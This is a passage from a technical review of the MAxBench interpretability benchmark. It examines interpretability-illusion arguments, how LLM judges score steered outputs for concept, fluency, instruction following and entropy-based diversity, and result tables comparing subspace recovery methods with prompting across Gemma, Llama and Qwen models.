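In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid directions that later layers ignore, since real activations naturally vary along those directions. They regard the effects as facts about representational geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

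They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

However, this result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 again. This weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they write that rescaling would strengthen it. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 once its remainder has length one, because only one direction affects the output of such a small network. The example therefore can't show whether the test works. The feed-forward block in GPT-2 writes to 768 dimensions, so the large drop there is more informative.

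Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. They count a direction that flips only 4% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they point out that a shift in log-odds can look large when nothing important has changed. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably change it. Both arguments are reasonable, because a partial shift can matter to how a model works but is weaker evidence than a changed answer.

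The two groups also disagree about experiments on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the larger GPT2-XL that could, for instance, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may simply have found a direction that produces the other answer.

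They largely agree about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, a direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for one in the feed-forward block. MAxBench intervenes in the residual stream, so the specific mechanism in the feed-forward block is less of a concern.

Sampling raises a version of the problem that this exchange does not settle, because a sampler makes up its values, whereas a patch copies values that the model produced on another input. If a recovered basis includes a direction along which real activations hardly vary, a large random weight can push activations far along it and trigger a dormant effect. PCA is fairly safe because it selects the directions of greatest variation, but a linear probe can select directions with little variation. ReFT-r1 trains its direction partly on how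 well it steers, so it could also learn one that steers well but that the model never uses on its own.

As a baseline, Appapogu and colleagues scattered samples in all directions around the concept's mean. The results give some recent evidence on how models react to unnatural activations. Gemma-3-1B's activations have 1,152 dimensions, so nearly 99% of the squared length of such random movement lies outside any given 16-dimensional subspace. The scores below are out of 2 and averaged over the concepts.

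| Model | Concept present | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.12 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Llama and Qwen mostly produced broken text, which makes the problem easy to see. Gemma-3-1B produced fluent text that often mentioned the concept. The shared mean probably accounts for much of this, and the random movement may have been small compared with the mean or weakened by a low α. Still, the result suggests that fluent text about animals is not enough to show that the activation that produced it was natural.

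Evaluators could check for this more directly by measuring how far h′ is from real activations along each basis direction, as well as its overall length. They could then remove the directions along which real activations barely vary and repeat the sampling. If the newts and eagles disappeared, the score probably depended on pathways the model rarely uses.

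## How are the decoded outputs scored?

MAxBench gives the 150 responses from one recovered representation four scores, for concept, diversity, fluency and instruction following, each from 0 to 2. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four. Appapogu and colleagues use the concept score to measure exclusivity and the diversity score to measure completeness.

### Three scores from AxBench

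The concept, fluency and instruction scores come from *AXBENCH*. Its main test set has 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. In its steering test, a Gemma-2 model answers AlpacaEval instructions while a method steers it towards one concept. The evaluators choose the steering strength on one set of responses and report the score on another.

A language model judge grades each response three times, with a separate prompt for each score. The researchers first tried a single prompt, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person.

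The harmonic mean of the three grades is

3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

and it counts as zero if any grade is zero. A response with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. As *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the procedure, AxBench calculates this for each response and then takes the ordinary average over all responses.

In the main steering result, prompting the model to include the concept beat the methods that change activations. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simpler methods. The leaderboard in the *AXBENCH* code repository had these average scores in November 2025. The four settings are two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

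| Method | Average score | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | 2 |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 4 |
| RePS | 0.720 | 4 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoder, filtered features | 0.508 | 2 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 4 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 4 |

HyperSteer trains a second network to generate steering vectors, and RePS trains a vector on preferences between responses. HyperSteer's lead is smaller than it looks, because prompting averages 0.903 on the two settings where HyperSteer was tested.

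Autoencoders' scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the features. Filtering the features roughly triples the score in the two settings that have results for both filtered and unfiltered versions, bringing autoencoders almost level with ReFT-r1. *Steering LLMs?* argues that autoencoders can even outperform simple baselines.

### The judge's instructions

MAxBench keeps the three scores and the scale but has its own prompts and a different judge, Qwen-3.6-27B. Each of the six concepts has its own concept prompt, while the fluency and instruction prompts are the same for all of them. For ANIMALS, the grades mean roughly this:

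| Grade | Concept | Fluency | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An animal word in its literal sense | Natural English, perhaps with small slips | Attempts the task, or could be the start of an attempt |
| 1 | An animal word in another sense | One limited defect, such as a garbled word | Related to the task but clearly departs from it |
| 0 | No animal word | A badly garbled opening, heavy repetition or a string of disconnected words | No meaningful attempt |

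A sentence about an eagle circling a mountain scores 2 for the concept, one about buying a used Jaguar scores 1, and one about a meeting at noon scores 0. Partial credit for the Jaguar sentence is reasonable because an activation that represents big cats could well make the model write "Jaguar" in a sentence about cars. But a region that represents car brands would get the same credit.

The instruction prompt is very lenient. The judge must ignore factual errors, must never penalise a response for stopping early, and must overlook an irrelevant beginning if the rest attempts the task. Under the fluency prompt, the judge must give a 0 to any response that starts with several garbled words, even if the rest is fluent. The steering fades over the course of the response, so this rule applies to the part that the sample affects most. A response that opens with a jumble of animal names and then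 answers the question properly could get 2 for instruction and 0 for fluency.

*AXBENCH* also reports that judges did much better when they had to explain a grade before giving it. The instructions in the MAxBench prompts also put the reason first, but the worked examples put the grade first. Nobody has reported whether this inconsistency affects the grades.

### Diversity as entropy

For the diversity score, the judge lists the animals in one response at a time. It converts each name to a standard form, so "lions" becomes "lion", and uses "Other" for animals outside the six categories. Appapogu and colleagues then pool the lists from all 150 responses and calculate the Shannon entropy,

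H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of all mentions that belong to one animal, or to one category. Entropy is zero if every mention is of the same animal, and it rises as the mentions spread over more animals and become more evenly divided. To put it on a common scale, they divide it by the logarithm of a maximum number of options:

- Instance diversity is H over individual animals divided by log Z. For a concept with a short, complete list of values, such as the days of the week, Z is the length of the list. For one whose full list is unknown, such as ANIMALS, Z is the number of responses, 150.
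- Category diversity is H over categories divided by log(K + 1), where K is the number of named categories and the extra one is "Other". For ANIMALS, K + 1 is 7.

The diversity score is the sum of the two. Days and years have no categories, so their diversity score is twice the instance diversity.

Suppose the judge finds 30 dogs, 20 eagles and 10 salmon in the 150 responses. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 1.01 with natural logarithms. The entropy over categories is also 1.01, because each category contains only one animal. So:

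instance diversity = 1.01 / log 150 = 0.20

category diversity = 1.01 / log 7 = 0.52

diversity score = 0.72

Three dogs, two eagles and one salmon would give the same score, because the shares are the same. One mention of each would give 0.78, so three mentions in 150 responses can score higher than sixty. Diversity therefore gives almost no information about how often the concept appears, so the concept score has to measure that. If each mention is literal and in a separate response, and no other response contains an animal word, the concept score is 0.80 for sixty mentions and 0.04 for three.

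Another problem with the scale is that its maximum of 2 is hard to reach, so a score of 1.60 is better than it looks. A region that produced all thirty of the benchmark's animals equally often would have an instance diversity of log 30 / log 150 = 0.68 and a category diversity of log 6 / log 7 = 0.92, for a total of 1.60. A score of 2 would require 150 equally common animals, with as many in "Other" as in mammals. That requirement isn't unreasonable, because "Other" can include real animals such as spiders and crabs as well as dragons.

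For days, the extraction prompt asks for "weekday" and "weekend" as well as the seven day names. If Z is 7 and all nine terms appear equally often, the diversity score is 2.26, above the supposed maximum of 2.

### Why the MAxBench score is often higher than the AxBench score

Most methods in the tables of Appapogu and colleagues have a higher MAxBench score than AxBench score. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three scores used in AxBench and a diversity score, so adding diversity raises the mean only if diversity is higher than the harmonic mean of the other three. Diversity is often higher than the reported AxBench score, but not by enough to explain the gap.

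The order of averaging can explain the difference. For example, two responses might be graded (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2) for concept, fluency and instruction. Their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average 1.0. Averaging each score across the responses first gives (1, 2, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.5. Averaging the scores first always gives a result at least as high as taking the harmonic means first.

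Readers can use the published averages to check which order the researchers used. The columns headed "from means" are harmonic means of the average scores in the tables.

| Method and model | AxBench, from means | AxBench, reported | MAxBench, from means | MAxBench, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference in means, Gemma-3-1B | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| DiffMean-r1, Gemma-3-1B | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
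| PCA, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Prompting, Gemma-3-27B | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.75 |

The reported MAxBench scores are close to the figures calculated from means, while the reported AxBench scores are mostly far below them. So the researchers almost certainly calculated the AxBench score response by response and the MAxBench score from means. The remaining gap for PCA on Llama is probably due to averaging over concepts, because its scores vary a lot between concepts.

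In the first row, the diversity score is 1.53. Using the reported AxBench score of 1.22 for three of the four components and the diversity score for the fourth would give a MAxBench score of 1.29 instead of 1.59. Most of the apparent improvement over 1.22 therefore comes from the order of averaging and is not evidence of good diversity.

Averaging is practical because diversity can be scored only for a set of responses, but averaging first hides whether the same responses get good grades on every measure. Suppose half of the responses mention animals but are garbled, the other half are fluent but don't mention animals, and all of them get 2 for instruction. No response is both fluent and about animals, so the AxBench score is 0. The average grades are 1, 1 and 2. With a diversity score of 1.5, the MAxBench score would be 1.26, which is higher than the 1.04 that DiffMean-r1 received on Gemma-3-1B.

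A better composite would keep the response-by-response score and measure diversity only among responses that succeed. In this example there would be no diversity to measure, so the result would be zero.

The harmonic mean also gives the lowest score the most influence. The effect of a small change in one component is inversely proportional to the square of that component's score. For DiffMean-r1 on Gemma-3-1B, with a concept score of 0.63 and a diversity score of 1.42, a small gain in the concept score raises the overall score about five times as much as the same gain in diversity. This is sensible if every component is necessary, but it means the MAxBench score mostly tracks the weakest component, which for many methods is the concept score.

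### Does the concept score measure exclusivity?

The concept score only partly detects unwanted concepts, because it rewards a response for containing the target concept and does not penalise it for containing others. Suppose the target concept is animals, but the recovered region represents "things that move". A response that mentions only a ferry gets 0, which correctly lowers the score. But a response in which a newt rides in a helicopter gets 2, the same as one that mentions only the newt. How much the score detects therefore depends on whether the unwanted concept replaces the animals or appears alongside them.

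The judge could not require responses to mention only animals, since a good answer about restaurants has to mention restaurants. To measure what the region adds, the evaluator could run all six concept judges on the responses and compare the grades with those for unsteered responses to the same prompts. The prompts for this already exist. If samples from the ANIMALS region raised the vehicle score, the region would contain something about vehicles.

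The concepts are also loosely defined. The vehicle prompt accepts "road", the plant prompt gives full marks for "garden" and "forest", and the country prompt gives full marks for "international" and "border". A region that represents road travel could therefore get a perfect vehicle score without producing any vehicles. The diversity score should catch this extreme case, because the extraction prompt asks for vehicles and would return an empty list, which has no diversity to measure.

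But a few vehicles are enough to avoid this. Suppose all 150 responses mention roads and get a concept score of 2, but only four mention a vehicle: a car, a train, an airplane and a canoe. If the extractor leaves out the roads, the instance diversity is 0.28 and the category diversity is 0.86, for a total of 1.14. With fluency and instruction scores of 1.8, the MAxBench score is 1.61. This example is made up and extreme, but it shows how a lenient concept score and a diversity score that ignores frequency can together give a high score to a region that hardly represents vehicles.

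Different sets of responses can produce the same average concept score. An average of 1.0 could mean that half of the responses mention literal animals and the other half mention none, or that every response mentions a Jaguar car. In the first case, the region produces the concept half of the time, while in the second it may represent something else. Publishing the share of responses with each grade would distinguish the two cases.

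### Does the diversity score measure completeness?

The extraction prompts and the concept judges use different definitions. For ANIMALS, the extractor has to include animal words used in other senses, so a Jaguar car counts as a big cat and the programming language Python counts as a snake. A response about programming can add a snake to the total. If other responses mention a real jaguar, the car might count as a separate animal because the prompt converts it to "big cat". The vehicle prompt similarly counts "train your model" as a train.

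For YEARS, the mismatch goes the other way. The concept judge gives full marks for "the '90s", but the extractor records only four-digit years. A model that writes "the '90s" in every response, with no four-digit years, would get a perfect concept score and have no recorded instances. The two scores measure somewhat different concepts, and the direction of the difference depends on the concept being tested.

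Generic words also add noise because "bird" and "creature" count as separate animals, so a response that mentions an eagle and then calls it a bird adds two instances. The judge also has to name each animal consistently, but it processes one response at a time, without access to its earlier outputs. In the example with 30 dogs, recording half of them as "puppy" would raise instance diversity from 0.20 to 0.27, even though the responses were the same.

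Entropy measures evenness as well as coverage, so even with perfect extraction, a region that matched the word frequencies of ordinary English would score somewhat lower on diversity. The penalty is modest. If the thirty animals appeared in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, roughly as word frequencies do, instance diversity would be 0.56 instead of 0.68. Equal coverage is also a defensible goal, since a model that represents axolotls only needs to be able to produce them, however often they appear in text.

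A more serious problem is that the MAxBench score barely falls when a category is missing. Suppose a region yields no fish but yields all the benchmark's other animals equally often. Its diversity score falls from 1.60 to 1.47. If the other three scores are 1.6, the MAxBench score falls from 1.60 to 1.57. The best methods on Gemma-3-1B have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across the benchmark's runs, so a drop of 0.03 would be easy to miss.

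A severe collapse does lower the score. If the same region yielded only the five mammals, diversity would fall to 0.32 and the MAxBench score to 0.80. The score is therefore good at identifying regions that produce a few similar values, but much worse at distinguishing nearly complete regions from complete ones. A list of the categories and animals that never appeared would be more useful than a single number for making that distinction.

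### How the scores vary together

Appapogu and colleagues checked whether their scores measure different things. They calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values, among the concept, fluency and instruction scores and the two kinds of diversity. They pooled the results from all models, methods, concepts, ranks and data splits.

The concept score had some positive correlation with both kinds of diversity. The researchers expected this, because diversity can reach its maximum only when all the responses contain the concept. This explanation fits instance diversity in ANIMALS. Ten mentions can give at most log 10 / log 150 = 0.46, even if every animal is different, so regions that rarely produce animals cannot score high. The explanation fits category diversity less well, because category diversity can reach 1 with only seven mentions. A likelier reason for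 that correlation is that badly located regions tend to produce few animals and repeat the same common ones.

Concept and instruction scores were negatively correlated. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering towards the concept makes it harder for the model to follow the instruction. This is plausible, but differences between models could produce the same pattern in pooled data. The affine methods score about 1.6 for concept and about 1.4 for instruction on Gemma-3-1B, compared with about 0.9 and 1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring the correlation within each model at several steering strengths would show how much of the trade-off comes from steering.

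Fluency correlated relatively weakly with the other scores. This supports keeping it as a separate score, since none of the others could replace it. The weak correlations do not show that the fluency grades are correct, because random grades would also correlate weakly with the other scores. Only a comparison with human ratings can test whether the grades are correct.

### Do people agree with the judge?

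The most relevant comparison of an LLM judge with human raters is in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini with the original AxBench prompts. Five people each rated 30 steered responses from six methods, all applied to one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The Pearson correlation, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none, was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the judge and the people.

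The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But 0.57 is only moderate agreement. One person's ratings account for about a third of the variation in another's, so part of the disagreement is probably over what the grades mean, and a better judge could not fully solve that.

Averaging over many responses reduces the judge's random errors. For example, if the judge's error on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.8, the random error in an average over 150 responses is about 0.07. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors. If a judge is too generous to one kind of response, methods that often produce it will get higher scores however many responses the evaluator collects.

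There is evidence that judges score instruction following generously. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers rated 1,200 responses on the judge's scale of 0 to 2, without knowing which model or method had produced them. They considered their agreement with the judge sufficient for concept and fluency but less satisfactory for instruction following. In 176 cases, about 15%, the researchers gave 1 and the judge gave 2. Without these cases, agreement on instruction following was close to agreement on the other two scores. The MAxBench instruction prompt requires a 2 in most doubtful cases, so its scores may be even more generous by a person's standards, although people following the same prompt would presumably be more generous too.

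Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a concept is present. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to sort steered responses into normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. The model's labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time. For the concept label, precision was 96% and recall was 92%, but the sample had only 26 concept-related responses, and using one annotator left disagreement between people unmeasured.

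*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with two annotators on 100 texts from steered diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing one token after another. After the annotators resolved their differences, the judge agreed with them on 97% of topics but only 73% of fluency grades on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement on fluency was at least 78% for the lowest and highest grades and 55% for the middle grade. If the same pattern holds on a scale from 0 to 2, the least reliable grade is 1, which is given for a Jaguar car or a single garbled word.

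These comparisons suggest that the concept grades are fairly reliable and the fluency and instruction grades less so. The comparisons support MAxBench only indirectly, because they used different judges and prompts. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges do not always agree with people, but they report no human check of Qwen-3.6-27B. Since one of the four models they test is also a Qwen model, a second judge from another developer would be a useful control.

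The diversity score has the least support, because none of these studies asked a judge to list and categorise everything a response mentions. For some concepts, a language model judge may not be necessary. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* supplements its judges with deterministic evaluators where they are available, and a computer can find the names of days or countries by comparing each response with a fixed list. This would record the same name in the same way every time, although it would not show whether "turkey" means the country or the bird.

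For the other scores, MAxBench could adapt the protocol in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Its raters assessed 296 responses from five methods, using three screens for each response. They graded fluency from the response alone, then saw the instruction and graded how well the response followed it, and finally saw the concept instead of the instruction and graded the response on that concept. They could not go back, so knowing the concept could not influence their fluency grades. MAxBench could add a fourth screen where raters list the animals in each response, and the evaluator could calculate diversity separately from the human lists and the judge's lists.

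## What have the benchmark results shown?

On three of the four models in MAxBench, telling the model to write about a concept worked better than sampling from any recovered representation of it. Among the recovery methods, affine subspaces centred on the concept's mean did best on three models and came close to the best on the fourth. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this lead to the offset, but their comparisons don't rule out other explanations.

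### How the researchers ran the comparison

The benchmark covers ten recovery methods and six concepts. Nine of the methods return flat regions, and one fits a spline. Four of the concepts, ANIMALS, COUNTRIES, VEHICLES and PLANTS, are divided into categories. COUNTRIES, for example, has six world regions, and PLANTS has five groups based on how the plants grow. Most categories contain five values. The other two concepts, DAYS and YEARS, have an order but no categories.

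For each concept, the researchers made ten incomplete versions of the data, called splits. For the four concepts with categories, five splits leave out a whole category, and the other five leave out individual values from across the categories. For DAYS and YEARS, the splits leave out some days or years. The researchers recovered a new representation from each split and scored 150 responses to it. For methods with an adjustable rank, they repeated this at five ranks from 1 to 16, or at three ranks for DAYS. PCA alone therefore produced 42,000 test responses per model.

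They also included three baselines:

- Prompting tells the model to make the concept the central subject of its answer and gives three worked examples. It does not change any activations.
- The isotropic baseline scatters samples in all directions around the concept's mean, so it uses the offset but no recovered basis.
- The embedding baseline uses token embeddings, which are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. An embedding of "lion" is the same in every sentence, so it contains nothing about context.

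The table shows MAxBench scores out of 2, averaged over the six concepts. The researchers used each method's best rank for each concept. The spline is missing because they tested it only on DAYS.

| Method or baseline | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference in means | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
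| PCA | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Isotropic baseline | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Embedding baseline | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
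| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The five methods centred on the concept's mean are within 0.10 of each other on every model. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because their standard deviations range from about 0.11 on Gemma-3-1B to about 0.5 on Llama. Every run used the same five test prompts, so the standard deviations don't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

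Using each method's best rank gives a small advantage to methods with several ranks to choose from. If all five ranks were equally good, scores varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researchers chose the rank from the test scores, the best of the five averages would be about 0.04 too high. That bias hardly matters on Gemma-3-1B, where affine methods lead DiffMean-r1 by 0.5 or more, but on Llama the linear probe leads DiffMean-r1 by only 0.07.

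### Do subspaces beat single directions?

Appapogu and colleagues report that multidimensional methods consistently score higher than one-dimensional ones. On Gemma-3-1B, the five methods centred on the mean scored 1.54 to 1.59, compared with 1.04 for DiffMean-r1 and 0.68 for ReFT-r1. The order is the same on the other three models, although the gap is much smaller on Llama.

The claim does not hold for the other two flat methods, autoencoder features and MFA. On Gemma-3-1B, autoencoder features scored slightly below DiffMean-r1, even though they could use up to 16 directions. MFA scored below both single directions on Gemma-3-27B and below DiffMean-r1 on Llama. Using more dimensions is therefore not enough to beat a single direction. The five methods that consistently do so also all use the concept's mean as their offset, which neither single direction has.

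The researchers also conclude that affine subspaces have greater recall, meaning that their outputs cover more of the concept. The evidence for this is weaker. The best affine method on each model has a diversity score only 0.07 to 0.16 higher than DiffMean-r1, and on Llama the linear probe's diversity is slightly lower than DiffMean-r1's. The difference in concept score is much larger:

| Model | Concept, best affine | Concept, DiffMean-r1 | Diversity, best affine | Diversity, DiffMean-r1 |
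|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.64 | 0.63 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.34 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.01 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 1.36 |

So DiffMean-r1 produces the concept much less often, but when it does, the values are nearly as varied.

The sampling rule, as printed, sends half of a single direction's samples away from the concept, which may explain some of the difference in concept score. If those samples never produced the concept, keeping only the other half would double DiffMean-r1's concept score, to 1.26 on Gemma-3-1B, 1.50 on Gemma-3-27B, 1.34 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen. If its other scores stayed the same, its overall score would be about level with pairwise difference in means on Gemma-3-27B, higher on Llama, and still lower on the other two models. This is the largest improvement the correction could produce, but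 it makes the advantage of subspaces uncertain on Gemma-3-27B and Llama.

ReFT-r1's scores are another reason to suspect the sampling rule. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means in AxBench, but lower than DiffMean-r1 on all four models in MAxBench. ReFT-r1 is trained to steer at a positive strength, while about half of MAxBench's random strengths are negative. The two benchmarks also use different concepts and models, so the sampling rule might not fully explain the change.

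Strength can also change what a direction does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. If ordinary concept directions behave at all like this, sampling strengths at random would mix several behaviours, and a direction that works well at one strength could get a low average score. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result shows that such directions are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

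### Is the offset more important than the basis?

Scores fell on all four models when Appapogu and colleagues set the offset to zero. They conclude from this that much of the advantage of affine subspaces comes from the offset, and that where samples are centred may matter more than the directions in which they spread.

The comparison puts linear subspaces at a disadvantage because the researchers used bases designed to work with an offset. PCA, for example, subtracts the mean and then finds the directions along which the remaining activations vary. None of those directions has to point towards the mean, so setting the offset to zero can leave the samples far from every real animal activation.

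A fairer linear baseline would use the same analysis without subtracting the mean. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, the first basis direction will point almost directly toward the mean. The subspace would then pass close to the animal representations, although a symmetric sampling rule would still put half of the samples on the opposite side of the origin from them. The experiment shows that samples need to be near the concept's mean, but a well-chosen linear subspace might still contain the concept.

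The isotropic baseline tests the opposite case, using the right centre but no recovered basis. It scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, so the recovered bases added only 0.15 to 0.20. The researchers suggest that this may indirectly support the view that concepts are prototypes, with a typical example representing the concept and particular values lying around it.

The claim that the offset matters more than the basis is well supported only for the smallest model. On the other three, the recovered bases added 0.72 to 0.82 (Gemma-3-27B), 0.85 to 0.91 (Llama) and 0.91 to 0.95 (Qwen). A good centre is of little use on these models if the samples move away from it in arbitrary directions. Both the offset and the basis are therefore necessary, and there may be no useful answer to which matters more.

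The difference between models could also partly reflect how far the baseline moves samples from the mean. If each coordinate varies by the same amount, the distance a sample moves grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates and Gemma-3-1B's have 1,152, so the same variation per coordinate moves a sample 1.9 times as far in Llama. An evaluator could separate the effect of direction from that of distance by moving the isotropic samples exactly as far from the mean as the affine ones. If the affine samples still did better, the basis would have to be responsible.

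An offset does not guarantee a good score. MFA's offset is the centre of a component learned from general text, yet MFA did worse on Gemma-3-27B and Llama than autoencoder features, which have no offset. The selected component may be in the wrong place for some concepts.

### Why does rank make so little difference?

The scores of affine methods were generally stable from rank 1 to rank 16, improving slightly for some concepts. A rank-1 affine subspace is a line through the concept's mean, so on this measure a line did nearly as well as a 16-dimensional space. This makes it harder to argue that DiffMean-r1 scores low because it has only one dimension.

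This is surprising for ANIMALS, because six equally distant categories need five dimensions, so we would expect diversity to rise until about rank 5. Perhaps the categories are not equally far apart, and one line passes close to most of them. Much of the variety may also come from somewhere other than the sampled points.

One likely source is the randomness in how the model chooses its words. Prompting uses no sampled points, so the model gets the same input every time it answers a given prompt. But prompting's diversity scores on Gemma-3-27B imply an instance diversity of about 0.70 for the four concepts with categories, which is as varied as 33 equally common names. Five fixed one-sentence answers could hardly contain that many names, so the model almost certainly gives different answers when it repeats a prompt.

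Steered responses presumably vary for the same reason. A single point near the centre of the animal region could lead to a lion in one response and a duck in the next. This explanation fits the result on Gemma-3-1B, where the isotropic baseline has a diversity of 1.53, the same as pairwise difference in means, even though the baseline has no recovered basis.

To measure how much variety the sampled points add, an evaluator could steer with the concept's mean alone, generate 30 responses per prompt, and calculate diversity as usual. A result close to 1.5 would mean that the affine methods' diversity scores mostly reflect how the model responds to a single point, while a much lower result would mean that the higher scores come from the spread of the samples.

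### Do curves do better than flat regions?

The days of the week are the only concept on which the benchmark compares a curve with flat (affine) regions. Relative to the affine methods, the curve did worst on Llama. We might have expected it to do particularly well there, because *manifold steering*, an interactive demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, displays the circle of days in Llama's activations.

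| Method, on DAYS only | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Spline through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline with days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| MFA | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |

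The complete spline clearly beats the affine methods on Gemma-3-27B, and it also beats prompting there. On Qwen it leads factor analysis by only 0.01, and on Llama all five affine methods beat it. On Gemma-3-1B, pairwise difference in means scored 1.81, which Appapogu and colleagues mark as the second-highest score for that model. The other affine methods and prompting all scored lower, so a spline must have scored highest, most likely the complete one.

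Appapogu and colleagues write that spline fitting has the highest overall performance on DAYS when all the days are available. Its average is the highest, but by a small margin. Factor analysis averages 1.79 over the four models, and spline fitting would average only 1.84 even with a perfect score of 2 on Gemma-3-1B.

The complete spline also used more data than the affine methods, because it passed through the average activation for every day while they were missing some days. The spline with days missing is a fairer comparison. It tied with the best affine method on Gemma-3-27B and did worse than all five on Llama and Qwen. The results on these three models therefore provide no evidence that a curve beats a flat region when both have the same information.

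This does not count against the circle itself, since the benchmark gives no credit for moving smoothly from one day to the next.

### Prompting leads on the larger models

On Gemma-3-27B, Llama and Qwen, prompting beat the best recovery method by 0.30, 0.48 and 0.31. This extends the AxBench result of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) to concepts with many values and to newer models.

On Gemma-3-1B, prompting scored 0.98, and every method except ReFT-r1 did better. The prompted answers were fluent and followed the instruction, but their concept score was only 0.67. That means a third of the responses mentioned the concept, if each one that did got full marks. The model seems to have had trouble answering the question and writing about animals at the same time. Changing activations avoids this because the model does not have to understand a request for animals.

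The prompting score gives a useful estimate of what a model can do. When Gemma-3-27B was asked to include animals, it nearly always did so while writing a fluent answer, so the sampled points fail to elicit something the model can produce. This gap does not show that the recovered region is wrong, because the mixing formula, the strength and the choice of layer can all lower the scores of a region that is in the right place.

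Most of prompting's lead comes from producing the concept more often. It is actually worse at spreading its answers evenly over the categories:

| Model | Concept, prompting | Concept, pairwise | Category diversity, prompting | Category diversity, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.99 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

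Here "pairwise" means pairwise difference in means, and the maximum category diversity is 1. In terms of completeness, this is the best result for the affine methods in the benchmark. It suggests that they produce examples from categories such as amphibians or rail vehicles relatively more often than a model that simply follows a request.

The worked examples in the prompts may explain some of this. The VEHICLES examples mention a cart, buses, sedans and bicycles, all road vehicles. The ANIMALS examples include mammals, birds and insects, but no fish, reptiles or amphibians. A model could easily copy this pattern. Prompts with examples from every category, or with no examples, would test more fairly how varied prompted answers can be.

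### Does the surrounding sentence help?

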